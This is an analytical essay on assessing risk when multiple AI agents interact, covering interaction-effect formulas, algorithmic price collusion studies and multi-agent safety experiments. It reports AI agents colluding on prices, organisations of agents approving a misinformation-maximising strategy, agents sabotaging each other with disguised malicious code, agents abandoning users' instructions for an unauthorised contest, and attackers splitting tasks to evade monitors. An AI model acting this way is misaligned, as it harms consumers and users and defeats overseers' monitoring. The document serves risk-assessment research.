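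Measuring a 10% probability to within one percentage point, at two standard errors, takes about 3,600 deliveries. The retailer would need that many after each history that matters, or about 3.7 million deliveries for 1,024 histories.

The actual loss may be far smaller than the bound. Congeduti and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the influence in simulations of a rover and a satellite, a network of four road junctions, and two firefighters protecting three houses. The agents generally did better as the average prediction error fell, and the rover came close to the best possible result after six rounds of training. This suggests average error is a good guide to performance in small problems.

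Average error is a less reliable guide to risk. A network can predict a supplier's behaviour accurately in ordinary weeks and badly in a shortage because its training data included few shortages. This would hardly affect its average error, but a risk assessor is mostly interested in the weeks it predicts badly. The bound is so loose because it covers those weeks too.

### Replacing a crowd with its average

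With enough other agents, an assessor may be able to model only their average behaviour and ignore which agent did what. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of the spread of disease, where the number of infected people nearby may matter but not who they are. They expect that influence-based abstraction can represent most problems of this kind, though they had not found that representing the problems this way makes them easier to solve.

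The other agents have to be roughly interchangeable, at least within a few types, and none can be large enough to shift the average on its own. For example, a retailer that buys a third of all chairs has to be modelled separately.

The omitted agents also have to vary independently after the model accounts for whatever they all respond to. Suppose 40 other retailers each order either 10 or 30 chairs a week, with equal probability. Their total averages 800 chairs, with a standard deviation of about 63, or 8%. With 4,000 retailers, the standard deviation would be only 0.8% of the average total. But if half the retailers used the same purchasing agent and always placed identical orders, the standard deviation would be about a quarter of the average total, whether there were 40 retailers or 4,000.

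The average is least informative when the harm depends on a threshold. If one more retailer orders 20 chairs, the expected total is 820. The factory can make 1,000, so a model that contains only the average predicts no shortage. With 40 independent retailers, a shortage would occur in about one week in 900. If the orders of twenty of them rose and fell together, it would occur in nearly three weeks out of ten, even though the average would be the same.

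When agents respond to the average, their responses must also produce that average. To check this, the analyst guesses an average and works out how the agents would respond to it. More than one average may meet this condition. In the earlier chair shortage, two do, because there are enough chairs if all 41 retailers expect enough and a shortage if they all expect one. The mean-field model includes both outcomes but doesn't predict which will happen.

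### Arrows nobody drew

All these methods assume that the structure is known. If the diagram is missing an arrow, the path test can lead a modeller to leave out an agent that matters. A retailer that didn't know the pricing agent could inspect the chairs would draw the version of the diagram without a signal and wrongly conclude that a price list was enough.

Retailers usually can't look inside a supplier's agent, and signals are hard to rule out when that agent uses a language model. A pricing agent that writes in ordinary sentences might reveal what it knows about a batch through its word choice, even if nobody designed it to. It is safer to draw the arrow unless there is a good reason to leave it out, such as a system that passes on only the price and a supplier whose agent has no access to quality records. Fewer agents can be left out this way, but an assessor can trust the result more.

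Agents can also disagree about what situation they are in. The purchasing agent may think the chairs are scarce while the pricing agent knows the warehouse is full. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward) states that ordinary multi-agent influence diagrams can't in general represent agents with different beliefs about the game or about each other's beliefs.

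### When the other agent changes

Influence-based abstraction assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed, but Congeduti and colleagues point out that a fixed policy could be a learning algorithm that changes its actions as it gains experience. For example, a pricing agent that raises its prices by 1% after every accepted offer is following a fixed policy. The assessor can still replace this agent with probabilities, as long as D includes the number of offers the purchasing agent has accepted.

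The assumption fails when someone changes the policy itself, for example by retraining the pricing agent or rewriting its instructions. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) deals with this problem for many agents learning at the same time, and notes that earlier influence distributions are no longer valid once the agents update their policies. If an update raised the probability of a late delivery from 10% to 20%, the distance from the old estimate would be 0.2. Over ten steps, the bound would be $4,000, twice the largest possible loss.

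The retailer may even cause such an update, for example if it makes its purchasing agent tougher and the supplier responds by buying a better pricing agent.

A clean result from the path test is more robust. In the version without a signal, accepting any quote below $60 is the best rule against every possible pricing rule. This remains true however often the supplier retrains its agent, unless the supplier also gives the agent new information or a new way to respond.

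If the purchasing decision does rely on the pricing rule, game theorists often fill in the missing rule by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own rule. Koller and Milch's procedure for solving groups of decisions finds such an equilibrium. But deployed agents may never reach one, particularly if their owners keep replacing them, and some games have several equilibria. When two decisions rely on each other, an error about one agent's rule can also cause an error about the other's. An assessor would therefore be wise to check the result against how the agents behave.

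### The best decision and the harm

The path test shows whether the purchasing agent's best rule depends on the pricing agent, but a risk assessor wants to know whether the harm depends on the pricing agent, and the two answers differ.

In the version without a signal, the pricing agent passes the test for being left out. Suppose, though, that the purchasing agent has a fault and accepts any quote up to $65, when the chairs are worth only $60 on average. If the pricing agent always asks $50, the fault costs nothing. If it always asks $64, the retailer loses an average of $4 per chair. The purchasing agent's best rule is the same in both cases, but the loss from the fault depends on what the pricing agent asks.

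An assessor can adapt the test by replacing the purchasing decision with the agent's actual behaviour, including its faults, and the retailer's utility with the harm. The assessor can't treat the quote as known, because the assessment has to cover every quote the agent might receive. This leaves an open path from the pricing rule through the quote to the harm, with or without a signal. Under this version of the test, few agents that deal with the retailer could be left out.

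Influence-based abstraction carries over better to risk assessment. If the probabilities are exact, the assessor can use them to predict what happens to a badly designed purchasing agent as well as to a perfect one, and so calculate expected losses. But this only covers harm that occurs inside the retailer's own model. Oliehoek and colleagues set aside an agent's influence on others because it isn't needed to find that agent's own best response. If one retailer's panic buying leaves hospitals without beds, the assessor can only count that harm by adding the hospitals to the model, and perhaps the agents that order for them.

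The error bound also needs changing, because it limits the loss from planning with the wrong probabilities rather than the error in an estimate of harm. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies how an AI adviser can reduce a person's control, uses a standard bound that is better suited. It compares two processes that start in the same state, neither of which has to involve an optimal decision. If the probability of any outcome at the next step never differs between them by more than κ, and each step scores between 0 and 1, their total scores differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)², where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

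An assessor could use the score to measure harm, with 1 as the worst possible harm in a step. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. A difference of 0.001 per step could then change the total by up to 10, and a difference of 0.01 could change it by up to 100, which is the full range of possible totals. So even if the retailer showed that a pricing agent changed the probabilities in each negotiation by no more than one percentage point, this bound alone would not justify leaving that agent out of a long-term risk model.

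## How interaction effects are measured

An assessor who can't prove that another agent is irrelevant can try to measure how much difference it makes. When two agents run together and produce a large loss, either might have caused some of it alone, so the assessor has to compare that loss with the loss expected if the agents didn't affect each other. There is more than one reasonable way to work out the expected loss.

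### Four measurements for two systems

The interaction effect is the part of the harm from several systems together that their separate effects do not predict. For two systems, if R is the expected harm,

interaction = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

Suppose the retailer loses $2,000 a year to bad deals when people do all the buying and decide on all requests for a higher spending limit. With the purchasing agent and human approvers, it loses $10,000. With human buyers and an agent that grants routine requests, it loses $3,000. With both agents, it loses $25,000. The interaction effect is 25,000 − 10,000 − 3,000 + 2,000 = $14,000.

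The last term adds back the $2,000 that people lose anyway, which is part of both single-agent figures and so is subtracted once too often. The purchasing agent adds $8,000 to this loss and the approval agent adds $1,000, so the retailer should expect to lose $11,000 with both, but it loses $14,000 more than that.

The effect can also be negative. If an auditing agent leaves human buyers' losses at $2,000 but cuts the purchasing agent's losses from $10,000 to $5,000, the interaction effect is $5,000 − $10,000 − $2,000 + $2,000 = −$5,000.

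When only the first agent is deployed, something else has to do the second agent's job. A supplier without a pricing agent might use a salesperson, a printed price list or last year's software, and the purchasing agent might do well against one and badly against another. An interaction effect is therefore always relative to a particular substitute. For a decision about whether to deploy an agent, the sensible substitute is whatever the company would use instead.

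### What no interaction looks like

The formula treats two systems as not interacting if their extra harms add up. That is natural for losses in dollars, but it causes trouble with probabilities. Suppose either of two agents can empty the retailer's shelves, the first with probability p and the second with probability q. If they fail independently, the shelves stay full only when neither fails, so the probability of empty shelves is

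1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq

The additive formula would give an interaction of −pq even though the agents don't affect each other. This error is negligible when failures are rare but becomes significant when they are common.

| Probability for each agent alone | Sum | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 20% | 19% |
| 40% | 80% | 64% |
| 60% | 120% | 84% |

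If each agent alone empties the shelves in 40% of tests, the additive formula gives an expected rate of 80% for the two together, while assuming independence gives 64%. An observed rate of 70% would therefore mean that the agents partly protect each other by the additive formula, but make things worse if independence is assumed.

Toxicologists have argued about the same problem for about a century. Chester Bliss used the independence formula in 1939 for poisons that kill in different ways, and people now call it Bliss independence. Siegfried Loewe had proposed another reference in the 1920s, which suits substances that act in the same way. Under Loewe additivity, two doses d₁ and d₂ do not interact if

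d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

where D₁ and D₂ are the doses of each substance that would produce the observed effect alone.

The choice matters because Bliss independence can indicate an interaction where there is none. Suppose one unit of a poison kills 10% of insects and two units kill half of them. A chemist pours the poison into two bottles with different labels and tests one unit from each together. Bliss independence predicts that 19% of the insects will die, since each unit alone kills 10%. Half of them die, so the chemist wrongly concludes that there is a dangerous interaction, even though both bottles contain the same poison. Loewe's formula correctly gives no interaction, because two units from one bottle would also kill half the insects and the sum is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

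If one copy of an AI purchasing agent has a 1% chance of crashing a supplier's ordering system and two copies have a 10% chance, the copies may be affecting each other, or the system may fail more often when it receives twice as many orders. An assessor can check by having one copy place twice as many orders. If the system still crashes 10% of the time, the number of orders explains the increase, so limiting total orders would help but changing how the copies communicate would not.

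Neither reference suits every mixture. In the early 1990s, researchers meeting at Saariselkä, Finland, recommended that anyone claiming synergy state whether it is relative to Bliss or to Loewe. AI assessors could easily do the same. For decisions about money or numbers of people harmed, the additive formula is useful because its result is in dollars or people, which the assessor can compare directly with the cost of preventing the harm.

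### When one retailer's test changes another's result

The formula also assumes that the assessor can observe each condition cleanly, which is difficult in a live market. In a drug trial, researchers usually assume that one patient's pill has no effect on another patient. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption is false, as with vaccination, which also protects unvaccinated people. Without interference, a retailer has two possible outcomes, one with a purchasing agent and one without, but interference among ten retailers gives each of them 1,024, one for every combination of retailers that might use an agent.

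Suppose ten retailers buy chairs from the same factory, and each runs out for 20 days a year. Five of them install agents that order faster, and these five now run out for only 10 days each. The factory makes no more chairs than before, so the other five run out for 30 days each, and the total across all ten is still 200 days. A before-and-after test at any of the five adopters would nevertheless show that the agent halves shortages. A comparison between the two groups would show an even larger benefit, with 20 fewer days of shortage for each adopter. If all ten retailers install the agent, none orders faster than the others, and each is back to 20 days.

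The same kind of test can miss a harm. If prices rise only once every seller in town uses a pricing agent, the first seller to install one will measure no effect. When the last seller installs one, the first seller's customers will start paying more, even though its agent hasn't changed, and that seller may attribute the increase to the season.

Researchers can get around interference by comparing whole markets in which different shares of the participants receive the treatment. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this for job-search help in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). In each of the areas served by 235 local employment agencies across ten regions, they randomly chose whether to offer help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible young people. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense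 of nearby job seekers who didn't. In an ordinary trial, this displacement would have looked like a benefit of the programme.

### The German petrol stations

German petrol stations adopted pricing software at different times and in different combinations, though not by random assignment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used this variation to measure what happens when one seller, or every seller, in a small market lets an algorithm set its prices. Developers say the software learns from past prices, sales, costs and competitors' prices, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

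The economists had unusually good data because German stations have had to report each price change in real time since 2013. They measured a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, which grows when competition weakens.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title. For each station, they found the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often it changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly its prices responded to crude oil, and how strongly they responded to local weather. A single change could have many causes, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most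 of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. For example, a struggling station might buy the software in the hope of a recovery. The economists therefore predicted whether a station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. A brand's headquarters may pay part of the cost, and its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one station. This technique, called an instrumental variable, would give misleading results if brands that supported the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

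The published study and the summary give the following results.

| Market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations together | About +15% |
| One station, no local competitor | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost +40% |

The software raised margins at stations with competitors but not at stations without them, which is the best evidence that it changed how stations competed. If it had raised margins by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

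The pattern is better established than its size. The Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024) gave 30% rather than almost 40% when it announced a talk by Ershov on the study. Hammond and colleagues quote 28% for markets with two stations, a figure from a 2020 working paper.

An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives results in cents for markets with exactly two stations, so the interaction formula can be applied. The draft identified adopters with three markers instead of four, so its figures measure something slightly different from the published ones. When only one station adopted the software, margins did not change. When both did, prices rose by 4 cents a litre and margins by 3.2 cents, or 38%, which implies a starting margin of about 8.4 cents. The interaction effect is 11.6 − 8.4 − 8.4 + 8.4 = 3.2 cents, which is the entire increase in margins. A careful test of either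 station's software against a human competitor would therefore have found no harm to drivers.

In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. The stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its competitor to follow at once has little to gain from cutting its price. The delay is what one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn this. Because of the delay, a three-month trial would probably have ended too early, even with both stations taking part.

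*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that Swedish stations using AI had somewhat lower margins on average, though their prices were relatively high during the afternoon peak. But only a handful of Swedish stations used AI, so most of those presumably faced competitors that didn't, and margins did not rise under those conditions in Germany either. The Swedish result is therefore a poor test of the German one. Sweden would provide a good test only if AI spread to all the stations in some towns.

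Nobody knows whether competing German stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that many adopted a product from a2i Systems. If both stations in a town used it, they might have raised prices because of something in the shared product rather than because two independent algorithms learned to respond to each other. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey which software stations use, since the two explanations call for different remedies. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, rated the 2020 working paper's evidence of collusion only "weak positive".

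### Five seconds in May 2010

The German study could compare thousands of stations, but many interactions that worry risk assessors happen only once. In those cases, the assessor has to reconstruct what each system would have done without the others.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published their official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. Markets were already unsettled that day when a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

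High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. With few other buyers, they sold largely to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, and the selling program was set to sell faster when volume rose.

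A trading program might be set to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of what other traders exchanged in the previous minute. If they exchange 100,000 contracts, it sells 9,000. If they pass the same contracts around twice as often, it sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy. Testing the program on a recording of an earlier day would not show how its sales affect trading volume, because the recorded volume can't respond to them.

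The price of the E-Mini fell by about 3% in four minutes, then by another 1.7% in 15 seconds. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Nobody rewrote the programs during the pause, and nothing happened to the companies in the index. This suggests that much of the fall came from the programs responding to each other, which the pause interrupted.

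The official report also describes a rough control. The same investor had sold a similar amount on an earlier day, using a mix of human traders and programs that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that day, compared with about 20 minutes in May 2010. But the earlier day differed in other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the selling program from that of market conditions. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the official report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to placing such orders.

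### Pricing experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market a thousand times and control who is in it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which each seller used Q-learning, a simple method that tries out actions and gradually learns which ones pay best. The algorithms could see the prices from the previous round but could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The economists measured the outcome as

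Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is the sellers' average profit, πN their profit under ordinary competition and πM the profit they would make as a single monopoly. A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

With two sellers, Δ was about 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. The economists then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm cut its price too, and both prices returned to about their earlier levels over the next several rounds. When the economists reduced the weight the algorithms gave to future profits, prices fell, as expected if the threat of retaliation had kept them high.

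The algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle down. A seller that changed its price every hour would take 97 years.

Language models reach prices above the competitive level much faster because their training data includes text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. They were instructed to maximise long-term profit and could not communicate with each other, yet they soon charged more than the competitive price. Some of their notes to themselves mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. When the instructions included a reminder that undercutting competitors usually increases sales, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

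Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game with newer models. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise their own profit. When they could communicate through a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices.

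The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are much weaker evidence because competition can produce them too. In the standard theory of this game, called Bertrand competition, sellers with the same costs undercut each other until they all charge just above the wholesale price. If the wholesale price were 10, eight agents all charging 10.01 would be competing fiercely, but not if they all charged 15. Anthropic doesn't report the prices, how many times it ran the game or which models it used, so nobody can calculate Δ from its account.

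### Collusion, mistakes or speed

Economists disagree about how to interpret such results. They are most concerned with collusion in which sellers keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them, but high prices can have other causes.

Two pricing algorithms may settle on a high price because neither has tried enough low prices to discover that undercutting is profitable. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) supports this explanation. Hansen, Misra and Pai have shown that algorithms that make similar errors at the same time can also end up with high prices. Better algorithms might reduce the harm in these cases, but sellers that punish undercutting on purpose could become more effective as they improve.

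The speed of repricing is another possible cause. In Brown and MacKay's model, sellers choose pricing algorithms rather than individual prices, and prices rise without any collusion. If one shop updates its prices every hour and another only once a week, the slow shop knows the fast one will match any cut long before the cut attracts many customers, so it doesn't lower its prices. The German stations' quick responses to price cuts fit this explanation as well as they fit learned punishment.

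High prices may also fade with experience. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm set their prices. Prices in these markets started higher than in the experiment's other markets but declined when the participants played the game again. Better demand forecasts can also make collusion harder, because a seller that expects a busy week has more to gain from undercutting its competitors that week.

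According to Clark and Ershov, competition authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between companies, so in most countries a company can independently adopt pricing software without breaking competition law, even if prices rise as a result. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the German petrol brands or their software suppliers.

Drivers who pay 4 cents more per litre are worse off whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what will happen next, what would help, and whether a risk assessor needs a second live agent. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios before companies use them, and flag any that retaliate against price cuts. A scripted competitor is enough for such a test, so testing one system at a time could catch an algorithm that has already learned to punish.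 It would miss one that starts out harmless and learns to punish after a year of dealing with another algorithm.

### A thousand and thirteen terms

Two systems have one interaction effect. Three systems have an effect for each of the three pairs, plus one for whatever the pairs don't explain:

I(1,2,3) = R(1,2,3) − R(1,2) − R(1,3) − R(2,3) + R(1) + R(2) + R(3) − R(none)

Ten systems have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Excluding the empty combination and the ten single systems leaves 1,013 possible interaction terms, including 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four.

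Larger terms are also harder to measure because they combine more results, each with its own random error. In the earlier example of 50 bad deals in 10,000 negotiations, chance alone moved the count by about seven. An interaction between two systems combines four such counts, so chance moves it by about 14. The term for all ten systems combines 1,024 counts, so chance moves it by about 224. To measure that term as precisely as a single count, the assessor would need 1,024 times as many negotiations under each of the 1,024 conditions.

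A well-chosen set of 128 combinations is enough to estimate all ten single effects and all 45 pair effects if no term involving three or more systems matters. That assumption could have failed for petrol. In the German markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Taken literally, this means that in a three-station market the single and pair effects are all zero, and the whole increase is in the term for all three.

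Measuring interactions is much easier when the systems are interchangeable, because only the number running matters. Ten systems then need just 11 conditions, from none to all ten. The petrol study used a similar simplification, counting how many stations in a market had adopted and ignoring which ones. For ten different systems, an assessor can measure the total interaction with 12 conditions: none running, each one alone, and all ten together. The result would show how much harm the tests of single systems miss, but not which systems to disconnect.

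All these designs require someone who can switch every system on and off. If the retailer runs only three of the ten agents, it can set up only eight on/off combinations, and the owners of the other seven keep updating and replacing theirs during the test.

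## Whether individually safe agents form a safe group

Testing each agent separately and letting the safe ones work together would save the retailer a lot of work, but it is only reasonable if safety composes, meaning that a group is safe whenever every member is. Some properties compose. If no agent ever signs a contract, for example, the group never signs one. But a spending limit of $20,000 per agent doesn't compose, because five agents can together spend $100,000.

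A group of agents may be unsafe because it can do things that none of its members can do alone, or because its members behave worse together than alone. Developers sometimes argue that an agent is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm. A group's new capabilities would undermine that argument even if every agent behaved as before. If developers instead argue that the agent could cause harm but doesn't, the assessor has to know whether it still behaves well with other agents.

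Whether an agent counts as "individually safe" also depends heavily on the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four safety benchmarks ranked the same twelve models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no better than chance. So a group of agents that all passed one benchmark may misbehave because that benchmark measured something else. The fairest comparison gives the same task to one agent and to several agents running on the same model, but some of the best-known studies don't include it.

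### What forty-five agents found together

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

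With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent ones found 21. The coordinating agents also processed more text, about 27 million tokens (word fragments) against 6.5 million. They still found more vulnerabilities per token, one for every 100,000 compared with one for every 310,000.

However, about half of the coordinating agents' 266 findings were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Even if all 27 million tokens are counted towards the core findings, the coordinating agents used about 200,000 tokens per core finding. Because the independent agents had only 21 findings, chance could explain much of the remaining difference.

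Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary, and they had only 12 findings in common. But the independent agents had 21 findings in total, so the swarm missed only nine of them.

The experiment changed two things at once, because the coordinating agents could both talk to each other and choose where to search. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to let 45 agents search wherever they liked without a forum. The swarm's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, so communication may well have helped. But the numbers don't show that the group found anything a single agent couldn't have found with more time.

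If the two methods are comparable per token, testers could account for a swarm by giving a single agent a bigger token budget. This is more likely to work for searching than for other tasks, because an agent that misses a bug doesn't spoil other agents' work. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, partly because current models rarely connect findings from different fields unless prompted, and another agent could supply the prompt.

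Groups can also achieve less than their size suggests. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because they avoided working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. All the games were bad, but the differences between models suggest that an assessor can't assume next year's agents will work together as poorly as this year's.

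A group can also be harder to monitor than its members. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which attackers divided a harmful task among several agents, and monitors that examined each agent's record separately failed.

### The same model, alone and in an organisation

The best evidence that agents can behave worse together comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues' *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They gave 12 tasks to single agents, as a baseline, and to organisations of agents running on the same model. The agents in an organisation had different roles, could communicate and worked towards a common goal.

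In ten tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

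With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, ethics mainly meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' ethics scores were lower by 0.48 in the consultancy tasks, 0.15 in the sepsis task and 0.14 in the news task.

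Single agents refused the consultancy work more often, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals removed only about 22% of the gap. A language model did the scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing where they came from. They gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The single agents also had some help, because the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the same roles before writing.

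Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what went wrong. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually did it without considering ethics, while a single agent could see the whole problem. The same thing could happen to the retailer. Suppose it told a coordinating agent never to buy from suppliers that break safety laws. If that agent asked another for the three cheapest quotes without passing on the rule, all three might come from suppliers that break those laws.

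Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had itself written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without comment. Simple forms of review did not close the gap between individual and group safety.

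Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task | Organisation's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both the single agents and the organisations behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same.

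I find the consultancy result the most worrying for isolated testing, even though the newer model did better. The upgrade raised the organisations' ethics score by about 0.50 but the single agents' score by only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The single agents may have had little room to improve. Still, a developer who tested only single agents would have seen hardly any difference between two models that behaved very differently in organisations.

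The gap was similarly large for Claude Sonnet 4, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or with other agents, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that good behaviour by a single agent does not always carry over to an organisation of agents, and their evidence supports that. The evidence doesn't show how often deployed organisations behave worse than single agents would.

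### Three agents with incompatible orders

Shen and colleagues' agents shared a goal, but in another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model had incompatible goals. Each had to translate a Python program on a shared machine into a different programming language, and none initially had information about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, and ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

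All the models quickly assumed the other agents were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging those agents. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

How the conflicts ended depended on the model. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene.

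This is a large improvement, but an episode that ended in a truce could still have involved damage beforehand. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then undid this and made peace. Some truces were also strange. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest, which nobody had authorised, to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

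Anthropic reports no run with a single agent, so the experiment can't show whether the presence of other agents made the agents aggressive. A suitable baseline would be to run one agent while an ordinary script keeps undoing its work. If the agent still attacked the script with disguised malware, testers could find the fault without any other AI system, as Christiano would expect. If it became aggressive only when its opponents fought back, testers would need to run several agents together to find the fault.

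### Votes, and facts that only one agent has

Groups can also correct their members' mistakes. Suppose three auditing agents each approve 10% of bad contracts, and their mistakes are independent. If the retailer follows the majority, it approves only 2.8% of bad contracts. With five such agents, it approves 0.9%.

But voting helps only when each agent is right more often than not. If a certain kind of contract fools each agent 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, it fools a majority of three 65% of the time. Voting also adds nothing if the agents all make the same mistakes.

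Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, where the agents' shared evidence was misleading. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had private facts that should have led the group to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes with each model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose correctly 17 to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice.

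A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the facts were sufficient and the groups failed to combine them. But the single agent knew more than any member of the group, so this comparison doesn't show that discussion made the members' judgement worse. A member deciding alone would probably have followed the misleading evidence too.

The retailer could lose money this way if all its agents knew that a supplier was cheap, but only the auditing agent knew that the supplier's factory had failed an inspection. The auditing agent might never mention the inspection, or the others might ignore it because they already agreed on the supplier.

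Making agents pay more attention to a lone dissenter could remedy this problem, but it could also mislead them if the dissenter is lying. In a related experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the source lied often, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making an agent generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

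The four sources in the lying experiment were scripts, so assessors can test for gullibility with one live agent, just as they can test whether a pricing algorithm retaliates. They would still need to test the whole group to find out whether its members volunteer what they know.

### How a bad instruction spreads

A group may also become unsafe because one agent goes wrong and influences the rest. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to break agents that ran continuously and had their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a virtual machine. Six agents shared two chat servers with people. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

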